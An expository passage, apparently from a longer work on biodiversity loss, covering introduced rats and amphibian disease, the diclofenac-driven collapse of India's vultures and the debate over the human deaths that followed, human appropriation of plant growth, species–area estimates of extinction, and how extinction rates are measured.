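Disease remains a danger, however. In 2013 scientists identified a related fungus that kills salamanders in Europe. Crawford-Ash, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines*, report that habitat loss is still the leading threat to amphibians and that climate change may be overtaking disease.

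The fungus has also harmed animals it does not infect. After it killed most of the amphibians near El Copé in Panama, the estimated number of snake species there fell by more than 20%, according to Zipkin and DiRenzo. Many of the snakes ate frogs, though some with broader diets declined too.

### How a by-product can outgrow its source

The smoke from a factory rises and falls with the factory's output. If each day's work releases k tonnes, n days release kn tonnes, and the smoke stops when the factory closes. A by-product that breeds can keep growing after its source stops. If N animals arrive and their number doubles every d months, there will be N × 2^(t/d) after t months. Two rats that doubled in number every three months would become 512 in two years and 8,192 in three, even if no other boat came.

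A rat population stops growing when food runs out or something else kills the rats as fast as they breed, so its eventual size depends on the island. According to the British Ornithologists' Union website, the rats on Big South Cape had no other rodents to compete with and few predators besides weka and an owl.

The amount of traffic mainly affects the chance that rats arrive. Suppose each landing has a one in 1,000 chance of establishing rats. The chance that at least one of n landings establishes them is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 landings, 50% for 700 and 95% for 3,000. A boat owner who made half as many trips would reduce the risk to an island without rats, but once rats were breeding there, even stopping all trips would not help the birds.

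Roy and colleagues make the same point about the whole world. Even if people introduced no new species, those already established would keep spreading. Some species begin to spread only long after they arrive, so past trade may eventually cause more damage than is visible today.

Breeding also makes a clean-up hard to finish. Removing 99% of the rats on an island may only delay the problem, whereas removing 99% of an oil spill solves most of it. In August 2011 conservationists dropped poison over Henderson Island in the South Pacific and killed huge numbers of rats. Someone saw a single rat the following March, and the population later recovered. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, compared the rats' DNA from before and after the poisoning and ruled out the arrival of new rats. The rats that survived had no resistance to the poison, so some had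 probably not eaten enough of it.

Failures like this are uncommon. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded. Eradication is much harder on continents and in the sea.

Most introductions also do little recorded harm. A museum expedition trapped a rat on Big South Cape in 1955, but surveys in 1956 and 1961 found no others, so that arrival apparently did not lead to a lasting population. Of the more than 37,000 introduced species established around the world, about 3,500 have documented harmful effects. The harm has a heavy tail, because a few of these species have each wiped out several others.

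### Why becoming rare does not save the victim

A predator that eats only one species usually cannot wipe it out, because the predator starves as its prey becomes scarce. A predator with other food can survive and keep eating the prey that remain.

Suppose a rare species has R animals and would grow at a yearly rate b without predators. Each of P predators kills a fraction a of the rare animals per year, so the population grows at the rate (b − aP)R. If the predators depend on the rare species for food, P falls as R falls, and the prey can recover once aP drops below b. If they mostly eat something else, P hardly changes, and the rare species keeps shrinking as long as aP is greater than b, however few animals are left. With b at 0.5 a year and aP at 1, a population of 1,000 would fall to a single animal in about 14 years.

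Rats come close to this second case. *Population Density and Spatial–Temporal Niche Use of Ship Rats* (2026) notes that they eat mainly plants and small invertebrates such as insects, and that birds and lizards are usually a minor part of their diet. An island can therefore support a large population of rats after they have eaten almost every wren. By contrast, a necklace maker may give up when shells become scarce, as a farmer collecting locusts for a bounty may when locusts do.

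Diseases can work the same way. A pathogen with only one host tends to die out when the host becomes too scarce to pass it on. But the frog fungus Bd has turned up in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species researchers have tested. Some of these species, such as the North American bullfrog, can carry it without becoming ill and can keep infecting a vulnerable species when only a few of its members remain.

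The simple model leaves out hiding places and assumes that predators find rare animals as easily as common ones. In practice, a few prey animals may go unnoticed. The wolf snail also depends on snails for food, although it eats many kinds. Its numbers have fallen since most of the *Partula* disappeared, perhaps because it ate so much of its own food supply. Gerlach thinks it now kills too few *Partula* to eliminate the remaining groups.

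## India's vultures and the human deaths that followed

In the 1990s Indian farmers began giving their cattle the cheap painkiller diclofenac. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure, and within years the country had lost more than 95% of its vultures. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) estimates that about 100,000 more people then died each year, because dead livestock rotted in the open or fed dogs and rats.

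Farmers kept giving diclofenac to their cattle no matter how few vultures were left, so the poisoning continued even though the drug's residue breaks down fairly quickly in the environment and cannot breed as rats do.

### What the vultures did

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, most of them from three *Gyps* species: the white-backed (or white-rumped), the long-billed and the slender-billed vulture. They eat only carrion, can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes and have stomach acid strong enough to kill most bacteria. Farmers relied on them to clear away dead livestock. Hindus do not eat cows and Muslims do not eat animals that died without halal slaughter, so people had little use for the meat.

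Frank and Sudarshan roughly estimate that if 40 million vultures each ate 5 kg of meat a week, together they would have eaten 10.4 billion kg a year, the weight of about 27 million cows.

### From an expired patent to dead vultures

Ciba-Geigy, now Novartis, introduced diclofenac for people in 1973. Its patent expired in the early 1990s, and Indian firms began to sell their own versions. By 1996 the price of injectable diclofenac had fallen to less than half its 1991 level. These prices are mostly for human medicine, and there is less evidence on when farmers began using the drug. In 2004 researchers asked 29 veterinary clinics when they had first offered it for livestock, and the median answer was 1994. Diclofenac works on cattle in about 15 minutes, while meloxicam, the main alternative, takes about four hours.

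In 1996 observers in Keoladeo National Park, south of Delhi, found only half of the 353 nesting pairs of vultures recorded there in 1984. Repeated counts along Indian roads, summarised in *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed*, show that by 2007 the white-backed vulture had fallen to 0.1% of its early-1990s numbers, and the other two species together to 3.2%.

People at first suspected a new disease, pesticides or even deliberate poisoning by Western countries. The main clue came from post-mortems, which showed that most of the dead vultures had visceral gout, a build-up of uric acid crystals in the tissues that follows kidney damage. According to *Race to prevent the extinction of South Asian vultures*, researchers identified the cause after realising that vets now widely used a drug, diclofenac, that could harm birds' kidneys. The breakthrough was *Diclofenac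 residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004), which reported that captive vultures died within days of receiving doses that a wild bird might get from a treated carcass. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) then reported diclofenac residues and gout in many dead vultures from India and Nepal too.

### How few carcasses were enough

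A small proportion of contaminated carcasses could account for the vultures' decline, even though only animals that died soon after treatment were dangerous. Green and colleagues (2004), in *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines*, used a model of vulture births and deaths and found that a lethal dose in between one in 760 and one in 130 of the carcasses available to vultures would have been enough to cause the observed declines.

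Such small shares were enough because a vulture feeds on many carcasses. If a fraction c of carcasses is lethal and a bird feeds on n carcasses a year, its chance of escaping poison is (1 − c)^n. Suppose it feeds every third day, or about 120 times a year, and one carcass in 250 is lethal. Its chance of escaping is then (249/250)^120, or 62%, so the drug kills 38% of the birds each year on top of other deaths. Vultures cannot make up such losses, because they first breed at about five years old and lay only one or two eggs a year. For comparison, *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures* gives annual declines of 22% to 48%.

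Green and colleagues attributed between 71% and 100% of the excess vulture deaths to diclofenac, depending on the model's assumptions. *Have population declines in Egyptian Vulture and Red-headed Vulture in India slowed* recounts that researchers sampled livestock carcasses in India in 2004 and 2005 and found enough of the drug to explain the decline alone.

### The ban of 2006

India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, and the vultures' decline slowed. But the drug remained legal for people, and surveys up to 2018 found that farmers and vets were still giving human doses to cattle. In 2015 the government restricted human injections to single-dose packs, which are less convenient for treating a cow.

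Some substitutes for diclofenac were no safer. Aceclofenac turns into diclofenac in the body, and *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* lists ketoprofen and nimesulide, but not meloxicam, as highly toxic to *Gyps* vultures. The government has since banned several other painkillers, according to *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes* (Choudhary, 2026).

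Before 2004, farmers and drug makers had no way of knowing that diclofenac killed vultures. Anyone who now gives cattle diclofenac made for people is breaking a ban meant to protect the birds, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse.

### Comparing districts with and without vultures

Nobody had counted India's vultures before the collapse because they seemed too numerous to count, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of each species' range. For each district, they calculated the share of land within each of the three species' ranges and averaged the three shares. They classed the top two-thirds of districts as highly suitable for vultures and the rest as less suitable. Their main sample contains the 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005, 75 of which were highly suitable. About 430 million people lived in these 153 districts.

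They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the death rate changed in the two groups. If the rate fell by 1 per 1,000 people in the less suitable districts and by only 0.5 in the highly suitable ones, the estimated effect would be 0.5 extra deaths per 1,000. Anything that changed death rates equally in both groups cancels out. This assumes that without the vultures' collapse, death rates in both groups would have followed the same trend, as they did from 1988 to 1993.

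After that the groups diverged. The gap was 0.65 deaths per 1,000 in 1996 and about 1.4 in 2005. But these figures allow only for differences between six large regions of India. The estimates become much smaller when Frank and Sudarshan also allow for differences between states:

| What the comparison allows for | Extra deaths per 1,000, 153 districts | Extra deaths per 1,000, 324 districts |
|---|---|---|
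| Yearly changes in each of six regions | 1.26 (0.19) | 0.72 (0.19) |
| The same, plus a steady trend in each state | 0.48 (0.16) | 0.26 (0.15) |
| Yearly changes in each state | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.14) |

All estimates are for 2000–2005. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The larger sample includes districts with gaps in their records.

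Frank and Sudarshan's preferred estimate is 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, which is 4.7% of India's death rate of 10.2 per 1,000 before the collapse. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.17 to 0.79. They calculate a total of 104,386 extra deaths a year. Applying the 0.48 rate to all 430 million people in the sample would give about 206,000, so the published total probably counts only the highly suitable districts. They value the damage at $69.4 billion a year, using $665,000 per life. Incinerators for all of India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year.

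Press summaries give different figures from the published article. The Week's *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million* gives an increase of 4.2%, more than 600 districts and half a million deaths in total. The published rate would give about 626,000 deaths over six years.

### Was it the vultures?

The best evidence for a causal link comes from comparing districts by livestock numbers. If rotting carcasses were killing people, deaths should have risen most where both vultures and livestock had been plentiful. Among districts highly suitable for vultures, those with above-average livestock numbers had 0.62 more extra deaths per 1,000 people than the others, while livestock made almost no difference in less suitable districts. Another change that happened in vulture areas at the same time would not easily explain this pattern. But the livestock difference also becomes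 small and uncertain once the comparison allows for yearly changes in each state.

Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues (2024), in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?*, reanalysed the data and called the estimate fragile. Some of them work on vulture conservation, and they accept that losing the birds may have harmed people's health. Their main concern is that the official registers missed many deaths, which Frank and Sudarshan put at about half. If registration improved faster in the districts highly suitable for vultures, recorded deaths would rise there even if no more people died. Those districts may have had more room to improve, because their recorded death rate before the collapse was only 4.2 per 1,000, against 5.3 in the others. Frank and Sudarshan suggest that vultures may have been keeping deaths down, but poor registration would also lower the recorded rate.

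Dalvi and colleagues found that recorded deaths rose most where they had been lowest, as one would expect if registration had improved. After adjusting for this, they found no significant link between vulture habitat and rising death rates. The adjustment is open to question, because a district with an unusually low figure in one year will tend to have a higher one later by chance alone, but they found no significant correlation without the adjustment either. They also compared districts within the same state. Recorded deaths rose more in the vulture districts in only four of ten states between 1993 and 2003, and in six of eleven between 1993 and 2005, about as often as one would expect by chance.

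States run the registers, so allowing for state trends should remove much of the error caused by better registration. That is a good reason to prefer 0.48 to 1.26, but any error from improvements confined to particular districts would remain.

The vulture maps are another weakness. Two of the critics remembered abundant nests in districts that Frank and Sudarshan classed as less suitable. Since 82% of districts lie entirely within the range of at least one vulture species, the comparison has hardly any districts without vultures if a single species is enough to clear carcasses. Frank and Sudarshan had tested the method on 376 North American bird species and found about a third more birds in the counties their maps rated highly suitable. The maps are therefore informative but rough. Random errors in the maps and vulture losses in the less suitable districts would both tend to hide an effect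 rather than create one.

McCartney (2024), in an open review of the critics' commentary, agreed that the maps were a major limitation and added that nobody had adjusted the death rates for age. If the population aged faster in areas where vultures lived, more people would have died there even if the vultures had survived. Frank and Sudarshan partly address this in their appendix. When they adjusted for the age mix in 319 districts, the estimate was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, but this analysis did not include state trends.

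The results are most robust for towns, where people live close together and carcass dumps often lie on the outskirts. Even in the larger sample and with controls for each state, the urban estimates stay between 0.61 and 0.65 extra deaths per 1,000, more than three times their standard errors. The loss of the vultures probably caused many deaths, but the figure of 100,000 a year depends heavily on how the analysis adjusts for differences between states.

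### Dogs, rabies and water

Frank and Sudarshan have only partial evidence on how the deaths happened. Dogs and rats spread disease and eat carrion less thoroughly than vultures do, so more of them could mean more rabies and other infections. In 2012, the districts that had suited vultures had more feral dogs than other districts. But India did not systematically count feral dogs before then, so those districts may always have had more. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply across the country after 1996, which could reflect more dog bites or, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, better access to treatment. Cities also largely stopped culling stray dogs and vaccinated and sterilised them instead, which may have let the number of dogs grow.

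The critics noted that rabies was falling nationally during these decades. McCartney replied that this does not refute the vulture explanation, because rabies could have fallen more slowly where the vultures had disappeared.

People also dumped carcasses in rivers. In towns in vulture habitat, dissolved oxygen in the water fell and faecal bacteria more than doubled compared with elsewhere. The monitoring was patchy, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

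### Two harms that nobody sought

Farmers used diclofenac because they wanted their cattle to recover, and drug makers sold it to make money. The drug would have worked just as well on cattle if vultures had been immune to it, so the birds' deaths were a side effect. The human deaths were a more indirect side effect, because people died from losing the free protection from disease that vultures had provided, not from diclofenac poisoning. Some of the dead may well have come from families that had used the drug on their own animals.

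Ornithologists noticed the missing vultures within a few years, but the first full estimate of the human deaths came about two decades after they occurred. A rise of less than 5% in the death rate, spread over many districts and common illnesses, is hard to detect without a comparison group, and disaster records don't list that kind of event.

### The vultures in 2025 and 2026

Vulture numbers in India have been roughly stable since 2007, with little sign of recovery, according to News Arena India. Down To Earth's *Vultures disappear from 72% of historical nesting sites, WII assessment reveals* reported in 2025 that a national survey by the Wildlife Institute of India had found vultures at only 120 of 425 historical nesting sites and at 93 new ones. The slender-billed vulture had disappeared from all 47 of its old sites and nested at only 12 new ones, all in Upper Assam in the north-east.

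Vultures are doing better in some places. Staff at Bandhavgarh Tiger Reserve in central India counted 388 vultures of all species in May 2026, up from 172 in early 2021, according to The Hitavada's *BTR* (2026). Conservationists are also releasing captive-bred birds, though Choudhary warns that electrocution is a growing threat to them.

Feral dogs now make it harder for the vultures to recover. The Wildlife Institute of India's *IDWH Vulture Report 2025* (2025) describes large numbers of dogs at carcass dumps, where they leave less food for the birds.

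## How farming and forestry take the energy other species live on

Feral dogs harm India's vultures by eating carcasses the vultures would otherwise eat. People do something similar to most other land animals on a much larger scale by taking plants, since nearly all animals eat either plants or other animals that ate plants. When farmers clear a forest to grow wheat and take the harvest away, they leave less food for everything that lived there. As with the locust, the harm is a side effect of growing food for people.

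The amount of plant growth people take is one measure of their pressure on other species. Researchers estimate that it roughly doubled between 1910 and 2005, while the world economy grew about 17-fold.

### Measuring the plant growth that people take

Plants capture energy from sunlight and use some of it to stay alive. The rest becomes new growth, or net primary production (NPP), which researchers usually measure in carbon. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the part of this growth that people harvest or prevent. There are two ways to calculate it:

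HANPP = potential NPP − NPP left in ecosystems

HANPP = harvest + change caused by land conversion

Potential NPP is what natural vegetation would produce on the same land in today's climate if nobody used the land. Researchers estimate it with computer models of vegetation because nobody can measure it on land that people have farmed for centuries. The change caused by land conversion is potential NPP minus the NPP of the plants there now. Harvest includes the straw and roots that harvesting kills, even if nobody uses them.

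Suppose a square metre of woodland would grow 600 grams of carbon a year. A farmer replaces it with barley, which grows 450 grams, and the harvest removes or kills 350. HANPP is the 150 grams lost through conversion plus the 350 lost through harvest, or 500 grams, which leaves 100 for other species. If the farmer then adds fertiliser, the barley might grow 650 grams and the harvest might remove or kill 550. The barley now grows 50 grams more than the woodland would have, so HANPP is 550 − 50, which is still 500. The harvest is 57% larger, and other species still have 100 grams.

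Real cropland now resembles the fertilised field. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) gives global totals for 2020, and dividing them by the area of cropland gives the average for a square metre. Natural vegetation would have grown 551 grams of carbon there. Crops grew 606 grams, of which people harvested 432 and left 174.

The harvest figures start from national crop statistics. Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) describe the conversion in *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production*. They subtract the water in the crop, add the straw and other residues, and allow for roots, which make up about 13% of the plant. In a field of annual crops, they count only the growth that the farmer loses before the harvest as left for other species.

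### From 13% to 25% in a century

The longest global series comes from Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*.

| Measure | 1910 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| HANPP, billion tonnes of carbon a year | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| HANPP as a share of potential NPP | 13% | 25% |
| HANPP per person, tonnes of carbon a year | 3.9 | 2.3 |
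| HANPP per dollar of output (1990 prices), kg of carbon | 2.5 | 0.3 |

HANPP grew by 116% over the period, with a range of 99% to 129% when Krausmann and colleagues allow for gaps in the data. Population grew by 274% and economic output by 1,655%.

For 2020, Matej and colleagues put HANPP at 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or 19% of potential NPP. Their methods differ from those used for the 2005 estimate, so this doesn't show that HANPP has fallen since then. For example, they use the lower of two estimates of how much cattle eat, where earlier studies used the higher one. The older series also counts plants that die in fires started by people, which Matej and colleagues do not list in their total.

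Cropland covers only 12% of the land but accounts for half of the 2020 total. People take 68% of the potential plant growth on cropland, 15% on grazing land, which covers more than a third of the land, and 11% in managed forests. The share is highest in Europe (36%) and Asia (30%), followed by Africa (20%). It is 13% or 14% in the Americas and in Russia with Central Asia.

### Why HANPP grew more slowly than the economy

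The main reason was that food and timber became a smaller part of the economy. Land use also became more efficient, mostly because crop yields rose. In 1910, farmers harvested 41% of cropland's potential growth, and another 49% was lost because crops grew less than the natural vegetation would have. By 2005, the harvest had risen to 69% and the loss had fallen to 21%. The total was 90% in both years, so farmers still left other species about a tenth of the average field's potential growth while harvesting far more from it. HANPP on cropland rose anyway because the cropped area almost doubled, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres.

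People also began to burn coal, oil and gas instead of wood, and tractors replaced draft animals. In Austria before 1950, feeding those animals took 15–20% of all farmland. Livestock farming became more efficient too. Producing a tonne of meat, milk and other animal products took 29 tonnes of grazed plants in 1961 and 17 in 2005.

An agent's throughput, the energy and materials it uses in a given time, is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The harm also depends on the damage per unit, which varies from place to place as well as over time. *Global Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production for Biomass Consumption* (Kastner, Erb and Haberl, 2015) calculates that producing a tonne of crops or wood in 2007 involved 3.9 tonnes of HANPP in North America and 17.4 in sub-Saharan Africa. On cropland alone in 2020, African farmers caused 1.6 tonnes of HANPP for each tonne of carbon they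 harvested, while Asian farmers caused 0.6. The Asian harvest was slightly larger than everything the natural vegetation would have grown.

The buyers of a product may also live far from the land that supplied it. Measured in HANPP, the European Union's imports of farm products were about twice its exports in 1986 and almost four times in 2007.

HANPP understates the harm from modern farming because it counts only lost plant growth, and some of the harm has shifted from displacing other species to poisoning them. A farmer who raises yields with pesticides may leave HANPP unchanged while killing many more insects. Over the past century, people increased water withdrawals for farming fivefold and doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen in the environment, much of it from fertiliser. Replacing firewood with coal reduced HANPP but added carbon dioxide to the air.

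Most farmers raised yields to get bigger harvests, not to leave more for wildlife. Any land this spared was a side effect, just as the damage was, and a new source of demand could reverse the gain. Krausmann and colleagues estimated that HANPP would reach 27–29% of potential NPP by 2050 if past trends continued, but 44% if the use of energy crops also expanded greatly. *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change* (Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that future pressure from land use depends heavily on crop yields and the demand for energy crops. Any other large new user of land or energy, including an AI, could have a similar effect.

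### How many species disappear with their habitat

HANPP measures lost food, not lost species. The traditional way to estimate species losses uses area instead. Larger areas contain more species, though not in proportion, and ecologists describe the pattern with the species–area relation:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and the group of organisms, and z describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. If habitat shrinks from A₁ to A₂, c cancels out and the fraction of species remaining is (A₂/A₁)^z. With z at 0.25, a common choice, losing half the habitat leaves 0.5^0.25, or about 84%, of the species, so about 16% disappear.

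| Habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

Values near 0.15 are typical of areas within a continent, and values from 0.25 to 0.35 are typical of islands. The choice of value can double the predicted loss.

The relation also implies that clearing a hectare removes more species when less of the habitat is left. With z at 0.25, clearing the first half of a forest removes 16% of its species. Going from 90% cleared to 99% removes a quarter of the original species, although it clears only 9% of the original forest.

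Clearing a region's forest can drive a species extinct only if the species lives nowhere else. In 1995 the ecologists Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins used this point to explain why so few birds had died out in eastern North America, where settlers had cleared about half of the forest. A 16% loss among the region's roughly 160 species of forest bird would have been 26 extinctions, but there were only four. Most of the 160 species also lived elsewhere. Only 28 were more or less confined to the region, and 16% of 28 is 4.5, close to the actual number. This match is encouraging but may be partly luck, because hunters helped to wipe out two of the four species, the passenger pigeon and the Carolina parakeet.

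The calculation also assumes that people clear fairly typical land. It would have predicted almost no risk to the Rocky Mountain locust, because the refuges that farmers ploughed were so small.

### He and Hubbell's objection

In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued that the species–area method overestimates extinctions. Surveyors draw the curve by searching larger and larger areas and counting a species when they find its first individual, but a species dies out only when its last individual does. If a tree species grows only in three separate groves, surveyors need to reach just one grove to record it, while loggers must clear all three to wipe it out. The area that contains the first individual is usually much smaller than the area that contains all of them, so using the curve to estimate how many species die out as habitat shrinks gives too high a number.

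He and Hubbell tested this with maps of forest plots and of songbird ranges in the United States, and found that the method could overestimate losses by more than 160%. With an error that large, a predicted loss of 16% would really be about 6%. They recommended counting the species that live only within the area to be cleared. They still regarded habitat loss as a real and growing threat, and warned against complacency.

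Henrique Pereira and colleagues replied in 2012 that the error depends on the pattern of clearing. At first, the species that survive are those in the remaining habitat. If that habitat is a compact block, like the blocks surveyors use to draw the curve, the curve gives roughly the right number. If loggers clear the middle of a forest and leave a ring around it, the ring will usually include a wider range of conditions than a block of the same area, so more species survive than the curve predicts.

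Joel Rybicki and Ilkka Hanski reported in 2013 that, in their simulations of habitat loss, He and Hubbell's preferred method counted only the species that vanished immediately because the clearing had destroyed everywhere they lived. It missed the many other species that kept some habitat but too little to survive for long. Hanski also argued that the ordinary curve can predict too few extinctions when the remaining habitat is in scattered fragments, because it is based only on the total area.

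He and Hubbell's argument is strong for species lost at the moment of clearing, but much weaker for species lost over the following decades. The 16% figure is best used as a rough guide to the share of species that will eventually disappear, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

### Species that are still alive but unlikely to last

Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt, meaning the species that are still alive but expected to die out because of damage already done. A forest fragment may still hold 20 birds of a species after logging. They may breed for years before a run of bad seasons or a shortage of females kills off the population. A long-lived tree can survive for centuries after the animals that spread its seeds have gone.

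If D₀ species are doomed when the clearing ends, and half of those remaining die out every h years, the debt after t years is D₀ × 2^(−t/h). Thomas Brooks, Pimm and Joseph Oyugi estimated in 1999 that h was roughly 50 years for birds in Kenyan forest fragments of about 1,000 hectares. Suppose a forest with 1,000 species loses half its area and 159 are doomed. At that rate, only about 20 of the 159 would be gone after ten years, about 80 after 50 years and 119 after a century, leaving a debt of 40.

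The debt is hard to measure. Researchers have often estimated it by subtracting recorded extinctions from the number that the species–area relation predicts, but He and Hubbell thought that much of this supposed debt was an artefact, because the predictions were too high. If only 61 species in the example were ever going to die out, the prediction of 159 would include 98 that were never in danger. Some extinctions are delayed, but a gap between predicted and recorded losses doesn't prove that the missing extinctions will happen.

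The delay can also give people time to save some of the doomed species by restoring enough habitat before the last animals die.

### Testing the link between energy and species

Area is a crude measure of what people take, because a heavily grazed grassland or a logged forest may still count as habitat. Energy should matter too, because less food supports fewer animals, and small populations are more likely to die out.

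In *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change* (2023), Reiter, Plutzar and colleagues tested whether HANPP could predict losses of birds, mammals and amphibians. They divided the world's land into squares of 20 by 20 kilometres and chose 3,575 in wilderness areas, where people take almost no plant growth. They used these squares to fit a statistical model that predicts the number of species in a square from its NPP, the region's evolutionary history and whether the square is on an island. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in the number of mammal species, 89% for birds and 79% for amphibians.

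They then applied the model to land that people use. For each square, they predicted the number of species twice, first with the potential NPP and then with the NPP that people leave, and took the difference as the predicted loss. Since nobody knows how many species most places used to have, they compared the predictions with a reconstruction that combined records of extinct species, changes in habitat and national lists of threatened species.

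The predicted and reconstructed losses had similar geographic patterns. The correlation was 0.68 for mammals, 0.60 for amphibians and 0.57 for birds, so the predictions account for about a third to just under half of the variation. The predicted losses were mostly smaller than the reconstructed ones. For each additional species lost in the reconstruction, the predicted loss rose by only 0.33 species for birds, 0.40 for mammals and 0.55 for amphibians.

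Part of that gap may come from the reconstruction, which counts every threatened species as a loss, although some will survive. It also leaves out newcomers, such as grassland birds that move in after people clear a forest. But the model also misses some harm. The frog fungus and hunting can wipe out animals in a forest without reducing its plant growth. In irrigated deserts such as the Nile delta, the model predicts that people have increased the number of species, because crops there grow more than the natural vegetation would. That extra growth may be of little use to desert animals.

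The correlations don't prove that taking energy causes species loss. Places where people take the most plant growth also tend to have more pesticides and more broken-up habitat. Places that started with many species have more to lose on either measure, which would produce some correlation by itself. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend using HANPP alongside habitat area.

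### HANPP as a planetary limit

Since 2023, HANPP has been one of the measures in the planetary boundaries framework, which some scientists use to judge whether people are putting the whole planet at risk. The framework sets limits for nine processes that keep the Earth in a stable state. According to Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), a summary of that year's assessment, the limit for HANPP is 10% and high risk begins at 20%. The assessment put the actual level at 30%.

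The 2026 assessment gives 21%, according to Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an online companion to the report. The drop from 30% to 21% is probably due to a change of method, since people almost certainly did not cut their use of plant growth by a third in a year. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) also reports that all seven of the limits people have crossed, including the one for the biosphere, were at their worst recorded levels. The change matters for the verdict because 21% is barely in the high-risk zone, and the 19% that Matej and colleagues found for 2020 would be just below it.

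All these estimates are above 10%, and so is the 13% that Krausmann and colleagues give for 1910, which suggests that people crossed the limit more than a century ago. If so, risk may start to rise at 10%, but ecosystems do not promptly collapse when people cross it.

A global average can also hide severe damage in particular places. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) uses a vegetation model to map HANPP for every year since 1600, together with a second measure of how far people and climate change have altered vegetation and its flows of water, carbon and nitrogen. It reports that 60% of the world's land is now beyond its local limit and 38% is at high risk. In 1900 the figures were 37% and 14%, according to *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2025), which adds that land use was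 disrupting the biosphere long before global warming did.

Stenzel and colleagues set the local limits by comparing their two measures with ten existing indicators of damage to the biosphere. One of these, the human footprint index, partly measures farmland, so it is bound to agree with HANPP to some extent. They have not yet found a threshold for the planet as a whole, so nobody knows how much of the land can pass its local limit before the damage spreads to the rest.

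## How many species have been lost, and how fast

The Red List includes just under 1,000 species that have become extinct since 1500. Some biologists think the true number is above 150,000. Biologists also disagree about whether extinctions are speeding up and whether the losses amount to a mass extinction.

### Measuring an extinction rate

Losing ten species in a century would halve a group of 20 species but barely reduce a group of 100,000. Biologists therefore measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). A species-year is one species existing for one year, so 1,000 species over 1,000 years make a million species-years.

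Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, count 80 mammal extinctions since 1500 and about 5,700 living species. Over the 520 years to 2020, the calculation is:

5,700 species × 520 years = 2.96 million species-years

80 extinctions ÷ 2.96 million species-years = 27 E/MSY

Biologists judge whether 27 is high by comparing it with the background extinction rate, the rate at which species die out without human influence and outside mass extinctions. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists several estimates for mammals, which differ enormously.

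| Background rate for mammals | Average lifetime of a species at that rate | How many times higher 27 E/MSY is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 E/MSY, from fossils | 560,000 years | 15 |
| 0.4 E/MSY, from fossils of the past 66 million years | 2.5 million years | 67 |
| 0.023 E/MSY, from the DNA of living species | 43 million years | about 1,200 |

The same 80 extinctions can therefore look 15 times or more than 1,000 times as fast as normal, depending on the background rate used. The lowest background rate is hard to believe, since it implies that a typical mammal species lasts about two-thirds of the time since the dinosaurs died out. Other researchers have criticised the DNA method behind it. But even the two fossil estimates differ more than fourfold.

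In *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (2015), Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues deliberately chose a high background rate. They used 2 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), rounded up from 1.8, where earlier studies had mostly used 0.1 to 1, and still found that mammals had died out 14 times as fast as expected since 1500. Andermann and colleagues estimate that mammals are now dying out at about 62 E/MSY, some 1,600 to 1,700 times as fast as 126,000 years ago. They got this far higher multiple by using a lower starting rate. Against a background of 2 E/MSY, it would be only 31.

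### Why the timescale matters

Extinctions often come in bursts, and almost any burst looks extraordinary when compared with a long-term average. Suppose a group of 5,000 species loses 500 in 1,000 years and none in the rest of a million-year period. The rate is 100 extinctions per million species-years over the 1,000 years but only 0.1 over the whole million. Palaeontologists can usually measure only the lower rate, because they can rarely date fossil extinctions more precisely than to within hundreds of thousands of years.

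The error can be large. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* (Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that earlier estimates of the rate of the mass extinction about 201 million years ago may be 100 times too low if it took 50,000 years instead of seven million. The figure of 1.8 E/MSY for mammals partly allows for the problem, because it comes from a study that measured rates over intervals ranging from single years to millions of years.

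The fossil record also lacks many of the species that people are most likely to wipe out. Nearly 30% of amphibian, reptile, bird and mammal species live where they have little chance of fossilising, and many species on small islands leave no trace. Similar species presumably vanished unrecorded in the distant past, so a background rate based on fossils is probably too low to compare fairly with a modern list of extinctions that includes many island birds.

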